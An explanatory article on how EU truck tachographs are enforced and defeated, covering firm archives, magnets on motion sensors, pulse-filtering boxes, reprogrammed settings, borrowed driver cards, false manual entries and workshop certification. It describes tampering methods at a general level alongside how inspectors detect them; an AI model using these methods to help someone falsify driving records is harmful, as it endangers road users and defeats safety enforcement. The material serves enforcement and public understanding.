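The longer period makes the most difference when inspectors check the limit on driving in any two consecutive weeks. On a Monday, an inspector can now look back over eight complete weeks instead of four, which gives seven overlapping pairs to check instead of three. The change also doubles the time in which inspectors can find an offence at the roadside. If they stopped a driver at random once a year on average, the chance of a stop while an offence was still within the period would rise from about 7% to about 14%.

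Drivers of trucks with digital tachographs must carry any printouts and handwritten records from the past 56 days, for example from days when the driver card was lost or faulty. They must also show the discs from any analogue tachographs they used in that time. The 56-day requirement applies only to these paper records. For the electronic record, the law requires only that drivers show the card, whatever it contains.

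An older card may hold only half of that period. The inspector can fill part of the gap from the vehicle unit, but only for days when the driver used that truck. If the driver moves between several trucks, there may be a few weeks that nobody can check at the roadside. The issuing country can require drivers to replace cards that no longer meet the technical specifications. Until drivers replace them, the rest of the record is at the firm.

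### The firm's archive

Regulation (EU) No 581/2010 requires firms to download data from each vehicle unit at least every 90 days and from each driver card at least every 28 days, as Data System's *Zdalny odczyt plików z cyfrowego tachografu* explains to its customers in Poland. The card interval stayed at 28 days when the period covered by roadside checks doubled, according to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants.

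Both download intervals leave time to copy the data before new entries overwrite them. A firm that misses one vehicle unit download can normally recover all the activities at the next, but if it downloads an older driver card late, it can lose rest periods that were entered by hand and recorded nowhere else. A quarterly download also misses nearly all of the second-by-second speed data.

When inspectors visit the premises, they can ask for the archived files and also read any tachographs and driver cards they find there.

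Because of this archive, the tachograph's data is also stored outside the truck, though authorities see the copies only on request. If the truck burns out or the firm sells it abroad, the signed files up to the last download should still be in the office. The copies give much less protection against the firm itself, which controls both the truck and the archive. Inspectors can detect an altered file by its signature, but the firm can delete a file and claim a computer failure. Inspectors can then check the original in the vehicle unit only while the truck is still available.

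Many firms now download tachograph files to the office over a mobile network instead of sending someone to the truck with a cable. Data System is one of the companies that sell this service. Much of the technology for routine reporting to an authority is therefore already in use, and legal rather than technical barriers keep authorities from receiving the files every night.

A company inspection also reveals things that a roadside check can't, because software can compare all the firm's vehicle files with all its card files, while a roadside inspector sees only one truck and one driver's recent history. Suppose a truck covered 150 km one night with no driver card inserted. The vehicle unit has no record of who drove, but the firm's other files may show that five of its six drivers were working in other trucks, while the sixth was supposedly resting.

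All the files may still be false in the same way if someone manipulated the motion sensor. The inspector then needs records that don't depend on the tachograph. The tachograph regulation doesn't list any, but a transport firm's accounts contain several. A toll invoice may show when the truck passed a toll point, a fuel receipt shows where and when it refuelled, and the freight papers give the places and dates of loading and delivery. If the tachograph shows the truck at rest from 13:00 to 22:00 but a toll invoice shows it on a motorway at 16:20, one of the two records is wrong, and the toll operator had no reason to falsify the invoice.

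Inspectors can also use fuel receipts as a rough check on distance. A truck that uses 30 litres per 100 km needs 180 litres for 600 km. If the tachograph records only 300 km for the same fuel, the truck would have used 60 litres per 100 km, which load and hills are unlikely to explain. A difference of 10% would prove little, since consumption varies by more than that with the weather, the load and the driver. Fuel receipts can expose a sensor that counts only half the pulses, but not a few hidden trips a month.

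These comparisons take time and depend on papers that the firm keeps. Freight papers are more reliable when the inspector can also get the customer's copy. The European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* describes a joint operation in which several countries combined roadside checks with simultaneous inspections of premises, which leaves one office less chance to warn another. The inspectors also had immediate access to national databases, which helped them identify serious violations.

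### Which firms do inspectors visit?

EU Directive 2006/22/EC requires each member state to rate transport firms by risk, based on the number and severity of their past infringements. Firms with a poor rating should expect closer and more frequent checks. Poland's rules, published in its official journal of laws, Dziennik Ustaw, list the infringements and give a formula for converting a firm's infringements into a risk level. The list includes misuse of the tachograph, excess driving and missed rest. The Polish system also covers the technical condition of the firm's vehicles.

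Through the rating, an offence that an inspector finds in one truck can lead to an inspection of the whole firm. The rating also affects which trucks inspectors stop at the roadside, even when the radio data show no sign of a violation. In Germany, BALM inspects companies when there are signs of regular or market-distorting violations, and it extends these inspections to the customers who order the transport. This is useful where a customer's delivery schedule leaves the driver no legal way to arrive on time.

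Past offences are a reasonable guide to future ones, and a firm that loses days of office work to inspections has a reason to improve its rating. But the rating reflects only the offences inspectors have found. A careless firm that records every late break may look worse than one that hides whole nights of driving, and a firm that nobody has checked has no record. Random inspections are the main remedy, because they can reach a firm whose trucks have not been flagged and whose rating is clean.

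## How did magnets defeat the motion sensor?

For years, a driver could hide hours of driving from a digital tachograph by using a magnet to stop the motion sensor from detecting that the truck was moving. The magnet left the tachograph's encrypted links, signed files and numbered seals intact, but the record they protected was false from the start.

### Why encryption did not help

The motion sensor detects the teeth of a turning gear through small changes in a magnetic field. A strong magnet nearby can mask those changes, so the sensor produces no pulses even though the gear is still turning. The vehicle unit then treats the truck as stopped and records rest if the driver has selected it.

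The encrypted link can't expose the magnet, because the sensor's own count is zero, which matches what the vehicle unit receives. Pairing still works because the sensor is genuine. The seal can remain intact because a magnetic field passes through the housing. The signature is also valid when the firm downloads the file.

The tachograph could not detect the error without a separate measurement of whether the truck was moving, which the law did not require until October 2012.

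A magnet can still leave traces in an older tachograph. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) lists unrealistic acceleration or deceleration, broken seals and logged events as signs that inspectors can find at the roadside. If the pulses stop while the truck is travelling at 80 km/h, the recorded speed may fall to zero within a second. Actually stopping that fast would require decelerating at more than twice the force of gravity, far beyond what a truck's brakes can do. But this evidence disappears after another 24 hours of movement. The magnet itself is harder to find because inspectors can't easily reach the motion sensor at the roadside.

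### From Dutch television to British courts

The Commission's Joint Research Centre reported on attacks against the digital tachograph in 2007, a year after the device became mandatory. The wider public heard about magnets in 2008. De Jong (2008) reports in *Dutch drivers use magnets to commit digitach fraud* that a television programme on the subject threw the Dutch transport business into turmoil. A union had made the practice public after one of its members faced dismissal for refusing to use a magnet.

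The union suggested that this kind of fraud was common, but almost all the officials de Jong spoke to thought the union was exaggerating. Neither side seems to have had figures. Some of the cheating may have been minor, such as moving a truck 100 yards to unload it without interrupting the driver's recorded rest. The threatened dismissal is more serious, because it suggests that at least one employer expected drivers to use the magnet.

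Magnets could also make the truck dangerous to drive, because other systems depend on the same speed signal. De Jong reported that some automated gearboxes might shift back into first gear, and that a very strong magnet might also disable the anti-lock brakes, apply the parking brake or cut the engine to half power. *If you fiddle with the electronics on a truck, you are fiddling* (2009), a Commercial Motor column giving the view of the British inspectorate VOSA, repeated these warnings. Both articles describe possible effects rather than actual accidents, and an inspectorate has an obvious reason to stress the danger.

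Shaun McKeown, a forensic vehicle examiner who works with British police, told SOE, a professional society for engineers, that workshops should print the tachograph's events and faults when a truck comes in with a broken gearbox. On some trucks, a working speed signal prevents a shift from eighth gear to third at high speed. Without the signal, a driver who knocks the selector by accident can make the gearbox seize.

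The speed limiter can fail in the same way. In January 2009, British officers stopped a Hungarian driver near Truro for travelling at 80 mph in a truck whose limiter should have held it to 56 mph. They found he had used a magnet to interfere with both the limiter and the tachograph. In October, a court in Rochdale heard the case of a Moldovan driver whose tachograph had recorded no driving as he drove into an inspection site. Examiners found a magnet on the sensor at the gearbox.

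In both cases described in Commercial Motor's *Tampering with evidence* (2010), officers had seen the truck do something that its own equipment should have prevented or recorded. An inspector who found the same trucks parked would have had much less evidence. Early in 2010, police in the English Midlands were finding magnets on 30% of the foreign trucks they checked, though they had targeted those trucks rather than choosing them at random.

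James Firth of the Freight Transport Association, which represents British firms that move goods, told Commercial Motor that nobody had predicted how easily a simple magnet could corrupt a digital tachograph. That may be true of its designers, but the Joint Research Centre's report was already three years old when he said it.

### The second motion source

The legal response came in December 2009. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) cites the Joint Research Centre's report and names magnets as a form of tampering that tachographs had to resist. Its main measures took effect in two steps, and the smart tachograph later added a third:

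- From 1 October 2011, workshops had to check during inspections that nobody had attached a manipulation device. If the tachograph had logged a suspicious event since the last inspection, they also had to check that the sensor on the gearbox was the one paired with the vehicle unit. They had to keep reports of broken seals and manipulation devices for at least two years.
- From 1 October 2012, new motion sensors had to resist magnetic fields or trigger a sensor fault. New tachographs also had to check the sensor against at least one independent source of information about the truck's movement.
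- From 15 June 2019, new trucks had to have a smart tachograph, which uses satellite positioning as the second motion source.

The 2009 regulation did not specify the second source. The European Commission mentioned positioning by satellite or mobile phone network, and moving parts of the vehicle. McKeown told SOE that the newer tachographs took a second signal from the anti-lock brakes or something similar, which made fraud easier to detect.

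The vehicle unit was required to log a motion conflict only if the motion sensor showed zero speed while another source showed movement for more than a minute. This test covered a magnet that made a moving truck appear parked. Comparing the two speeds while both sources showed movement was optional, so a sensor that missed only some pulses might pass.

The smart tachograph's vehicle unit must also calculate the difference between the satellite receiver's speed and the motion sensor's speed at least every ten seconds. It takes the differences from the last five minutes of movement, discards the highest fifth so that a few bad satellite readings don't cause a false alarm, and averages the rest. If the average stays above 10 km/h for five minutes, the unit logs a motion conflict.

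If a truck travels at 80 km/h while its sensor shows zero, the difference is eight times this threshold. If the sensor shows 72 km/h instead, the difference stays below the threshold. The recorded distance would then be a tenth too short, but the tachograph would still record all the driving time, which matters more for the limits. The European Commission also exempts calibration and periods without a satellite position.

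None of these measures corrects the record, so a hidden trip can still appear as rest, with a logged event beside it. The event records when the motion conflict began and ended, but not the route. Under the EU's 2014 regulation, the tachograph must delete satellite positions that it used only to check the sensor, and no user may see them. The 2009 regulation kept motion conflicts off the driver card, so an inspector who read only the card would have missed them.

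### Four hidden hours

In this invented example, a driver parks at 18:00 after nine hours of driving and selects rest. At 20:00 the driver sets off again with a magnet on the sensor, drives for four hours at 80 km/h, parks at midnight and sleeps until 05:00. The tachograph shows 11 hours of uninterrupted rest, exactly the normal daily minimum, but the driver has driven for 13 hours and slept for five, and the truck is 320 km further along its route than the record shows.

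| Evidence | What it shows | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Tachograph's odometer | The same reading at 18:00 and 05:00, though the truck is in a different place | Every digital tachograph |
| Motion conflict | An event lasting about four hours | Tachographs with a second motion source |
| Recorded positions | The working day ends in one place and the next begins up to 320 km away | Smart tachographs |
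| Border crossing | The truck enters another country during the driver's rest | Version 2, if the route crosses a border |
| Toll record | The truck passes a toll point at 21:30, 120 km from where it was supposedly parked | Outside the truck, on toll roads |
| Engine data | Four hours of running under load, and about 96 litres of fuel at 30 litres per 100 km | Trucks whose engine computer stores such data |

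With a tachograph from 2008, only the odometer reading would come from the device itself, and an inspector would expect a parked truck's odometer to stay unchanged. The reading becomes suspicious only if the inspector can establish where the truck was at 18:00. An early digital tachograph doesn't record satellite positions, so evidence of the truck's location would have to come from elsewhere. McKeown mentions fuel and port tickets, motorway cameras and data stored in the truck's other systems.

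With a smart tachograph, a single download would contain several of the contradictions in the table.

The odometer becomes more useful if the driver repeats the trick. Two such nights a week would hide about 33,000 km a year, but the tyres, brakes and engine would still wear with the true distance. McKeown told SOE that workshops should be suspicious when parts fail earlier than the recorded mileage explains. Unrecorded distance also delays maintenance, and in his example a truck gets a major service after 75,000 miles instead of 50,000.

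### Why were there still magnets in 2026?

Police were still finding magnets 14 years after the second motion source became compulsory in new tachographs. trans.info's *Lorry ‘rested’ while driving* describes a case near Santiago de Compostela in Spain. Officers saw a truck moving, stopped it and found that its tachograph was recording rest. There was a magnet on the sensor near the gearbox. An authorised technical centre then tested the truck and found that the tachograph recorded rest during driving when the magnet was in place but worked normally without it. The investigators reported both the driver and the firm's manager.

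Police arrested a 51-year-old truck driver in Elefsina, near Athens, Greece, according to Newpost's *Συνελήφθη οδηγός φορτηγού στην Ελευσίνα για επέμβαση στον ταχογράφο* (2026). They said a magnet had stopped the tachograph from recording his driving and rest times and had disabled the speed limiter. British officers had found the same combination in 2009.

Neither report gives the age or type of the tachograph, so there are at least two possible explanations. The trucks may have had equipment from before October 2012, which some trucks may still use legally. Or they may have had newer equipment that logged a sensor fault or motion conflict but continued to record rest. The Spanish test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it shows what activity the tachograph recorded but not whether it also logged an event. A driver with newer equipment might still use a magnet, hoping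 that nobody would read the logged events.

A third possibility is that a newer sensor failed to resist or report the magnet as the law requires. That would be a weakness in the new equipment, but these two cases provide no evidence of it. The European Commission predicted in 2011 that the new requirements would make manipulation more complicated but not impossible.

### How long did the repair take?

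Old equipment remained on the road because the 2009 regulation applied only to new installations and explicitly did not require owners to replace working tachographs. Member states could approve more secure models and software upgrades for existing ones before the deadline, but no owner had to buy them.

| Date | Step | Years since the 2007 report |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Commission adopts the new requirements | 2 |
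| October 2012 | New tachographs must have a second motion source | 5 |
| June 2019 | New trucks must have satellite positioning | 12 |
| End of 2024 | Trucks working abroad must have replaced analogue and first-generation digital tachographs | 17 |
| August 2025 | Trucks working abroad must have replaced version 1 smart tachographs | 18 |
| No date | Trucks working only in their own country | |

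By 2010, more than 1.5 million vehicles had digital tachographs, and owners were registering about 400,000 new commercial vehicles a year, according to the European Commission. At that rate, roughly 2.5 million vehicles would have received a digital tachograph before the second motion source became compulsory. A general recall would have made all their owners pay to fix a weakness that only some of them exploited. Without a recall, the weakness could remain for as long as those vehicles were in use.

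In 2016, the European Commission expected vehicles working abroad to have smart tachographs only after 15 years, which would have left old recorders in cross-border traffic into the 2030s. EU legislators shortened the period in 2020.

The EU's amendment lists four groups of older recorders: analogue tachographs, digital ones built to the rules in force until September 2011, and those built to the rules that applied from October 2011 and from October 2012. The last group already had to have a second motion source. All four groups had the same deadline at the end of 2024, so the tachographs most vulnerable to magnets had no earlier deadline. Version 1 smart tachographs had a separate deadline in August 2025, which had little to do with magnets because they already compared the sensor with satellite data.

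The European Commission allows first-generation digital tachographs to stay in use for domestic transport until the end of their life. A truck from early 2012 that never works abroad can therefore still have a motion sensor that neither resists magnets nor reports them, and a vehicle unit with no other data to check the sensor against. Such trucks are becoming rarer as they wear out, but a domestic haulier who wants to cheat has a reason to keep one.

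## How are software, devices and driver cards used to cheat?

A magnet interferes with the motion sensor from outside. People also cheat by adding electronics, changing the vehicle unit's settings or software, replacing the tachograph, driving with someone else's driver card or entering false information. These methods produce different false records, and inspectors need different evidence to expose them.

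| Point of attack | What the record shows | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sensor or added electronics | Rest during driving, or too little speed and distance | True distance from another source, a motion conflict, a broken seal |
| Settings or software of the vehicle unit | A normal trip with false speed and distance | Settings that differ from those the workshop stored |
| Illegal or second tachograph | A false record, or only part of the truck's history | Serial numbers, pairing records, gaps in the odometer readings |
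| Another person's card | Real driving under the wrong name | The photo on the card |
| No card | Real driving with no name | The vehicle unit's own memory |
| False manual entries | Work recorded as a break or rest | Delivery notes and other papers from outside the truck |

### Devices switched from the cab

French gendarmes reviewing data from a truck at Saint-Jean-d'Angély, in western France, found that its tachograph had recorded only 301 of the 634 km it had covered, according to Trans.info's *This lorry drove 634 km while tachograph showed only 301*. The driver eventually handed over a remote control and admitted using it to conceal driving time. At 80 km/h, the missing 333 km would take more than four hours, almost as much driving as the law allows before a 45-minute break. The driver also couldn't produce the licence required for international haulage, and the authorities demanded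 a deposit of €3,750.

Drivers were using remote-controlled devices to cheat before tachographs became digital. In the late 1990s, the British government paid Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, to look for weaknesses in the planned digital system. *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* (Anderson, 1998) describes a small cylinder on the tachograph cable, disguised as a voltage regulator, which the driver controlled with a key fob. One press lowered the recorded speed by 10%, a second by 20%, a third reduced it to zero, and a fourth restored normal operation. Police who stopped a speeding truck and couldn't find the device had trouble getting a conviction, because the sealed and apparently well-calibrated tachograph contradicted their radar.

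EU legislators required an encrypted link between the sensor and the vehicle unit to defeat such devices. Anderson's *Monitoring and Metering* (2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, explains that the sellers responded with a box that imitates a gearbox. The genuine sensor sits inside the box, which can pass all, some or none of the truck's pulses to the sensor. The sensor encrypts whatever it receives. The EU's 2009 rules against manipulation devices therefore include any that alter the data "prior to encryption".

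The second motion source should expose a box like this, at least when the box hides all movement. Yet German police and transport inspectors found a concealed switch in an almost new truck, which should have had a smart tachograph. Trans.info's *Routine roadside check in Germany ends with €30,000 fine* reports that the switch made the tachograph record rest during driving and that the installation disabled important safety features. Either the tachograph logged a motion conflict and the driver hoped nobody would read it, or the installation also defeated the satellite check.

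The driver is often not the one who pays for this equipment. The British inspectorate DVSA suspects that haulage bosses are behind much of the cheating, according to Commercial Motor's *Drivers' hours falsification* (2017), because the more advanced devices are complicated to install and often turn up in whole fleets. Anderson had already heard of an operator that had wired all its vehicles to interrupt the pulses on demand. A British driver with 13 false records told a traffic commissioner, the official who regulates hauliers and their drivers, that cheating was the only way to keep the job. The driver had a reason to blame the employer, but the explanation fits DVSA's suspicion.

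In the 1990s, drivers could buy the key-fob devices at ferry terminals and transport cafés. If police catch only the drivers, the sellers can stay in business. Since 1 August 2026, it has also been an offence in Sweden to manufacture, develop, own, distribute or sell a device designed to manipulate tachographs. The word "develop" could matter for altered software, which a seller can copy at almost no cost.

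### Altered settings and software

*La Guardia Civil sorprende un camión circulando con el tacógrafo manipulado* (2026), published by Spain's interior ministry in November, describes a traffic patrol's check of a truck on the AP-7 motorway near Cartagena. The tachograph's activity record looked entirely normal and showed no speeding, but in the device's internal menu the officers found settings that differed from those the authorised workshop had stored at the last official inspection.

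With the altered settings, the truck could reach 96.7 km/h, above the 90 km/h limit for this kind of transport. An authorised technical centre confirmed that someone had reprogrammed the tachograph to record false speeds and distances. The ministry's statement first says officers arrested the two drivers, then describes them as under investigation for forging documents. It does not report a conviction.

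The fraud was hard to see, probably because it changed the record so little. Speed limiters usually take their speed from the tachograph. If this tachograph held the recorded speed to 90 km/h while the truck was doing 96.7 km/h, the record was about 7% too low. In nine hours at top speed, the truck would cover 870 km and the tachograph would record 810 km. The driving time would still be correct, so the fraud would let the driver go faster but not hide extra hours.

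The satellite check might never have detected the fraud, because the true and recorded speeds differed by only 6.7 km/h, less than the 10 km/h that triggers a motion conflict. The officers found it by comparing the current settings with the workshop's.

Dishonest fitters did much the same to analogue tachographs, often setting them to show about 90% of the true speed. Inspectors could prove it by comparing the setting inside the instrument with the one on its plate. Anderson wondered in 1998 what evidence a digital tachograph would provide instead. As in the Cartagena case, the workshop's stored values can serve as such evidence, provided that whoever changes the settings cannot change them too.

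Altering the software would be more serious than changing a setting, because the original program logs events and calibrations even when a setting is wrong. A replacement program could calculate false values, leave out the events and sign the result with the vehicle unit's genuine key. Anderson warned in 1998 that the move to digital tachographs made it possible to modify their program code. The Spanish ministry's "reprogramming" could mean either kind of change, although the evidence it describes is a difference in settings.

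If the software is false, an inspector has to rely on evidence the software doesn't control, such as toll records or a workshop test. In *Monitoring and Metering*, Anderson reports that officials thought an unrealistic journey was about as easy to spot with digital tachographs as with analogue ones, but that the devices used to fake it were harder to find. Nobody had collected comparative fraud statistics to test this.

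### Illegal recorders

During a three-day truck check at Rødbyhavn, a Danish ferry port, police fined the driver of a German-registered truck 108,000 kroner, or about €14,500. Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (2026) reports that the fine was for an illegal tachograph and sixteen trips without a driver card inserted.

An "illegal" tachograph may be counterfeit, altered or too old, because a German truck working in Denmark has needed a version 2 smart tachograph since August 2025. Using an outdated tachograph is an offence, but its record may be accurate. The sixteen trips without a card are therefore the clearer sign of cheating at Rødbyhavn.

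Anderson expected criminals to make entirely fake digital tachographs that would look genuine from the outside but contain extra functions for the driver or the firm. Criminals had already made fake cash machines. The certificates in today's tachographs make a full counterfeit difficult, because a forger would have to extract a certified key from a genuine vehicle unit.

A second genuine vehicle unit would pass the signature check, but each unit would hold only part of the truck's history. The driver card might contain trips missing from the unit in the cab, and the odometer readings would not match the card's. The motion sensor's pairing records can also show whether the unit in the cab is the one that belongs there.

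### Another person's card, or none

The transport solicitor Andrew Woolfall told Commercial Motor in 2017 that driving without a card is the most common tachograph offence. Drivers who don't want to take a break remove the card, drive on and put it back 45 minutes later. The card then shows a break, but the vehicle unit has recorded the driving, so anyone who compares the two will find the fraud.

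EU rules require firms to check that their drivers comply, but Woolfall said that many never make this comparison. Woolfall's explanation was that the law requires them to download the data but not to analyse them, which understates their duties. The check takes time and earns them nothing, and a firm that benefits from the extra driving has even less reason to do it.

Using a borrowed card avoids the most obvious clue, distance recorded without a named driver, and each cardholder's hours may look legal. During a targeted check in The Hague's Bouwlust district in October 2026, inspectors caught a driver using someone else's card. According to Transport Online's *Ernstige tachograaffraude bij transportcontrole Den Haag* (2026), the driver could not show any record of driving and rest times and lacked "code 95", the entry on a driving licence that proves a professional qualification. A borrowed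 card can therefore hide a driver's lack of qualification as well as long hours.

Driver card misuse found in a roadside check can take months to investigate. On 28 April 2026, officers stopped a truck at random near Siero, in Asturias, Spain, and found that the card in the tachograph belonged to a woman who was not in the vehicle. Coro (2026), in *La Guardia Civil investiga a tres personas por manipular el tacógrafo*, reports that investigators then spent two months tracing the driver's and the firm's documents and authorisations. They placed three people under investigation: the 44-year-old driver, the cardholder, and the transport manager, who may have instigated the fraud.

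The radio query would have done little to help inspectors find this truck, because it shows whether a valid driver card is present but not whose card it is. An inspector has to stop the truck and check that the card belongs to the driver. Unless the firm has other offences on record, only a random stop is likely to lead to that check.

Drivers get extra cards by borrowing them from friends who seldom need them, for example because they usually drive vehicles under 3.5 tonnes, or by applying in two countries where they have addresses. Since 2018, member states have had to share data with Tachonet, a European database that is supposed to catch duplicate applications. *Monitoring and Metering* says the database doesn't seem to work very well. An applicant who leaves out a middle name in one country may get past it.

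In 2011, the European Commission was considering merging the driver card with the driving licence, but the two are still separate. James Firth of Britain's Freight Transport Association supported the idea. He called misuse of driver cards a serious security issue in Commercial Motor's *Beating the fraudsters*. People would probably be less willing to lend out their licence than a separate driver card, because they need the licence whenever they drive.

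A driver can also destroy an incriminating card. The rules allow the driver to keep driving for 15 days while waiting for a replacement. An occasional failure is hard to prosecute because static electricity ruins about 1% of cards a year. A record of the driving remains in the memory of each truck the driver used.

These frauds use genuine cards, whereas Anderson had mainly feared forged ones. The prototype he examined in 1998 stored the same secrets in many cards, so anyone who broke into one could have produced others in bulk. The final design gives each card its own key, which makes copying much harder but doesn't stop one driver from handing a card to another.

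### False entries

A driver can log unloading as a break without any equipment or an accomplice. A firm that told the driver to make the false entry is unlikely to report it, so the evidence must come from elsewhere. If a delivery note shows that the driver was unloading at 12:20 and the tachograph shows a break from 12:00 to 12:45, the break is false.

Satellite positioning has made other false entries harder. On paper charts, drivers had to write down where they started, and some chose a village with a very common name (Spain has 17 called La Hoya) so that officers could not work out the distance. Other drivers set the clock wrong or presented a hitch-hiker as a relief driver. A smart tachograph records the starting position itself and corrects its clock by satellite, and a relief driver now needs a card.

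### Does abuse of procedure still outnumber tampering?

Anderson drew on a UK Vehicle Inspectorate survey of 1,060 convictions for tachograph offences. More than two thirds of the convictions involved no tampering. The table adds together the survey's separate figures for mechanical and electronic tachographs.

| Offence | 854 convictions of drivers | 206 convictions of operators |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of procedure | 68% | 71% |
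| Tampering with the power supply, pulses, cables or seals | 25% | 21% |
| Tampering with the tachograph itself | 5% | 7% |
| Radio-controlled and similar devices | 5 convictions | 1 conviction |

Anderson's *Monitoring and Metering* gives rounded totals of 70%, 20%, 6% and less than 1%. These match the original figures except for the second, which should be about 24%.

"Ghosting", in which a firm pretends to have more drivers than it does, was a very common abuse of procedure. Anderson's example is a firm that sends one truck a day in each direction between Dundee and Southampton. The trip is about 800 km and takes about ten hours, too long for one person to drive every day, so the firm should have four drivers. It employs two, who meet halfway at Penrith, swap trucks, put in new paper charts and drive home. If an officer stops one of them, the driver shows the current chart and only one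 of the two charts from each earlier day, alternating trips to Penrith with trips home, so that he appears to have spent every other night in Penrith. Firms that had to produce supporting papers, such as pay records and ferry tickets, often reported that their office had burned down.

If both trucks have digital tachographs, the swap is visible because the driver's card records both trucks. During the long changeover from analogue to digital, however, a firm could use one truck of each kind, leaving each driver with five hours on a card and five on a chart. This became much harder in cross-border work at the end of 2024, when trucks working abroad had to stop using analogue tachographs. Firms could also get a card for a driver who didn't exist, a practice known as ghosting, which Commercial Motor (2010) described as still common.

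The survey counted only offences that prosecutors could prove. Six convictions involved radio-controlled devices, although intelligence suggested that their use was becoming widespread. Anderson attributes the small number to the difficulty of finding the devices. The true share of tampering was therefore probably higher than its share of convictions, by an unknown amount.

Recent cases look more evenly divided. The French, German and Cartagena cases involved tampering, those in The Hague and Siero involved borrowed cards, and the Rødbyhavn driver had both an illegal tachograph and sixteen trips without a card. But these six cases are a poor sample because they all reached the news, and a hidden switch is more newsworthy than a missing card. Counting offences instead of drivers can also distort the comparison. Austrian police found 34 offences when they stopped one driver on the A10 motorway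 on 3 November 2026 on suspicion of manipulating driving and rest records, according to Transport Online's *Poolse vrachtwagenchauffeur betrapt op manipulatie tachograaf* (2026). That driver would count as much as 34 others who had each left out a card once.

Woolfall's experience suggests that simple abuse of procedure was still the most common offence in 2017, more than a decade after digital tachographs became mandatory. A new survey of convictions would be needed to show whether this remains true now that most trucks in international traffic have smart tachographs.

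Better technology has sometimes made tampering more common. When electronic tachographs replaced mechanical ones, convictions for tampering with the supply rose tenfold, because an electrical signal was easier to interrupt than a rotating cable. Experienced enforcement officers told Anderson that the main problem was the priority governments gave to enforcement, and he reached the same view in 2020. In the 1990s, inspectors usually caught tampering by noticing an impossible journey, such as one from Dundee to Southampton recorded as 600 km, rather than by finding the device. The French gendarmes also started from an implausible distance.

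## Who certifies and maintains the recorder?

Cryptography can prove which tachograph produced a record, but not that the manufacturer designed the device well or that the workshop set it up honestly. EU law therefore requires outside bodies to certify each model before it goes on sale, and allows only approved workshops to install, calibrate or repair tachographs. In the United States, manufacturers of similar recorders certify their own products, and the regulator has removed many of them from its list.

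### Three certificates

The European Union's 2014 regulation requires manufacturers to get type-approval for each model of vehicle unit, motion sensor and card. A manufacturer applies to an authority in one member state, and the application must include three certificates.

| Certificate | Issuer | What it confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A certification body designated by the Commission | The model meets its security target |
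| Function | The type-approval authority | The model works as required, including in the physical and electrical conditions of a truck |
| Interoperability | A single laboratory under the Commission's authority | The model works with the other tachographs or cards it will meet |

The interoperability test matters because a Finnish driver's card has to work in a Spanish truck, whichever companies made the card and the vehicle unit.

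A security target is a document that states what a product must protect, against which threats and how. Evaluators check the product against it. The regulation lists eight security functions that the certificate must cover, and the examples below show what each could mean for a tachograph.

| Security function | Example |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | The vehicle unit rejects a copied driver card |
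| Authorisation | A company card cannot open calibration |
| Confidentiality | The buyer of a used truck cannot read data that the previous owner locked |
| Accountability | The vehicle unit stores the workshop's card number with each calibration |
| Integrity | Nobody can change yesterday's driving time in the memory |
| Audit | The vehicle unit logs an attempt to open its case |
| Accuracy | The recorded distance matches the sensor's pulses |
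| Reliability of service | A power cut does not corrupt the stored records |

A product can meet its security target and still be easy to defeat if the target leaves out a threat. The first digital tachographs had to meet the high level of ITSEC, a European standard for security evaluation, but drivers defeated them with magnets.

A manufacturer may submit a model to only one member state. It can choose which one, but it can't try one authority after another until it finds a lenient one. The other member states must then accept the approved model and may not refuse to register a truck because of it, so a careless authority in one country could let a weak tachograph into all of them. If another country finds a general defect, it may ban new sales and installations within its territory. If the approving country disputes the defect, the two countries have four months to agree. If they don't,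 the Commission has six more months to decide.

The manufacturer must also notify the authority before changing an approved model's hardware or software, and the authority may ask for updated certificates. A manufacturer therefore can't legally add a hidden function after approval. This procedure probably also slows security fixes.

### What happens when someone finds a weakness?

Under Article 20 of the regulation, manufacturers must keep testing their products for vulnerabilities. The approving country sets the interval between tests, which may not exceed two years. The certification body runs its own tests to confirm that people with publicly available knowledge cannot exploit known vulnerabilities.

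An attack using a magnet would fail that test today because the method is public. According to the European Commission, popular television programmes in the Netherlands, Italy and France had covered it by 2011. An attack that a specialist sells privately might pass until its details become public.

A manufacturer may not put a component on the market if its own tests reveal a vulnerability in it. If the certification body's tests reveal one in a product already on sale, the manufacturer or the certification body must tell the approving authority. The authority must make sure the problem is fixed, inform the Commission without delay and, if necessary, withdraw the approval. Read literally, Article 20 does not require a manufacturer to report a flaw that its own tests reveal in a model it has already sold, although it must still prevent or limit exploitation of the flaw.

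The tachograph's motion sensor was sensitive to magnets, a weakness that predates the 2014 regulation. The EU's 2009 rules addressed it only in new equipment.

The other weakness was in the encryption. In 2010, the Joint Research Centre found that some of the security mechanisms the law prescribed were no longer strong enough for ITSEC's high level. The law had no procedure for replacing them as code-breaking improved. The European Commission warned that certification bodies might become unable to certify new tachographs, even ones that followed the law exactly. New trucks received stronger cryptography with the smart tachograph in 2019.

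In both cases the older equipment stayed in use. Withdrawing an approval can stop further sales of a faulty model, but Article 16, which governs withdrawal, does not specify what should happen to units already installed.

### Approved workshops

Member states approve the workshops and must check that each has trained staff, suitable equipment and a good reputation. A workshop card is valid for at most one year, and the authority must repeat these checks before renewing it. If a workshop loses its approval, it also loses its cards. Authorities must publish lists of approved workshops and the cards issued to them, so an inspector who finds an unfamiliar workshop in a tachograph's calibration record can look it up.

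At the inspection every two years, the workshop must check at least that:

- the tachograph is working, is fitted correctly and suits the vehicle;
- the type-approval mark and the installation plaque are in place;
- all seals are intact and effective;
- nobody has attached a manipulation device or left traces of one;
- the tyre size and the actual circumference of the tyres are right.

Tyre size affects the recorded distance because the sensor counts turns of a gear rather than measuring distance directly. If a tyre with a radius of 50 cm loses 1 cm of tread, it turns about 2% more often per kilometre, so the tachograph records about 2% too much distance.

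The authorities audit each workshop's procedures at least every two years, especially its security measures and its handling of workshop cards, though they may do this without visiting. Each year they must also make unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of workshops to check the actual calibrations, inspections and installations. If a country did only the minimum and chose workshops at random, about a third of them would go ten years without an unannounced audit.

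Inspection reports offer limited help in catching dishonest workshops between audits. A workshop has to write a report only if it had to correct an irregularity, and a dishonest workshop is unlikely to record irregularities it ignored. The workshop may also keep the reports itself for the required two years, unless the member state requires it to submit them.

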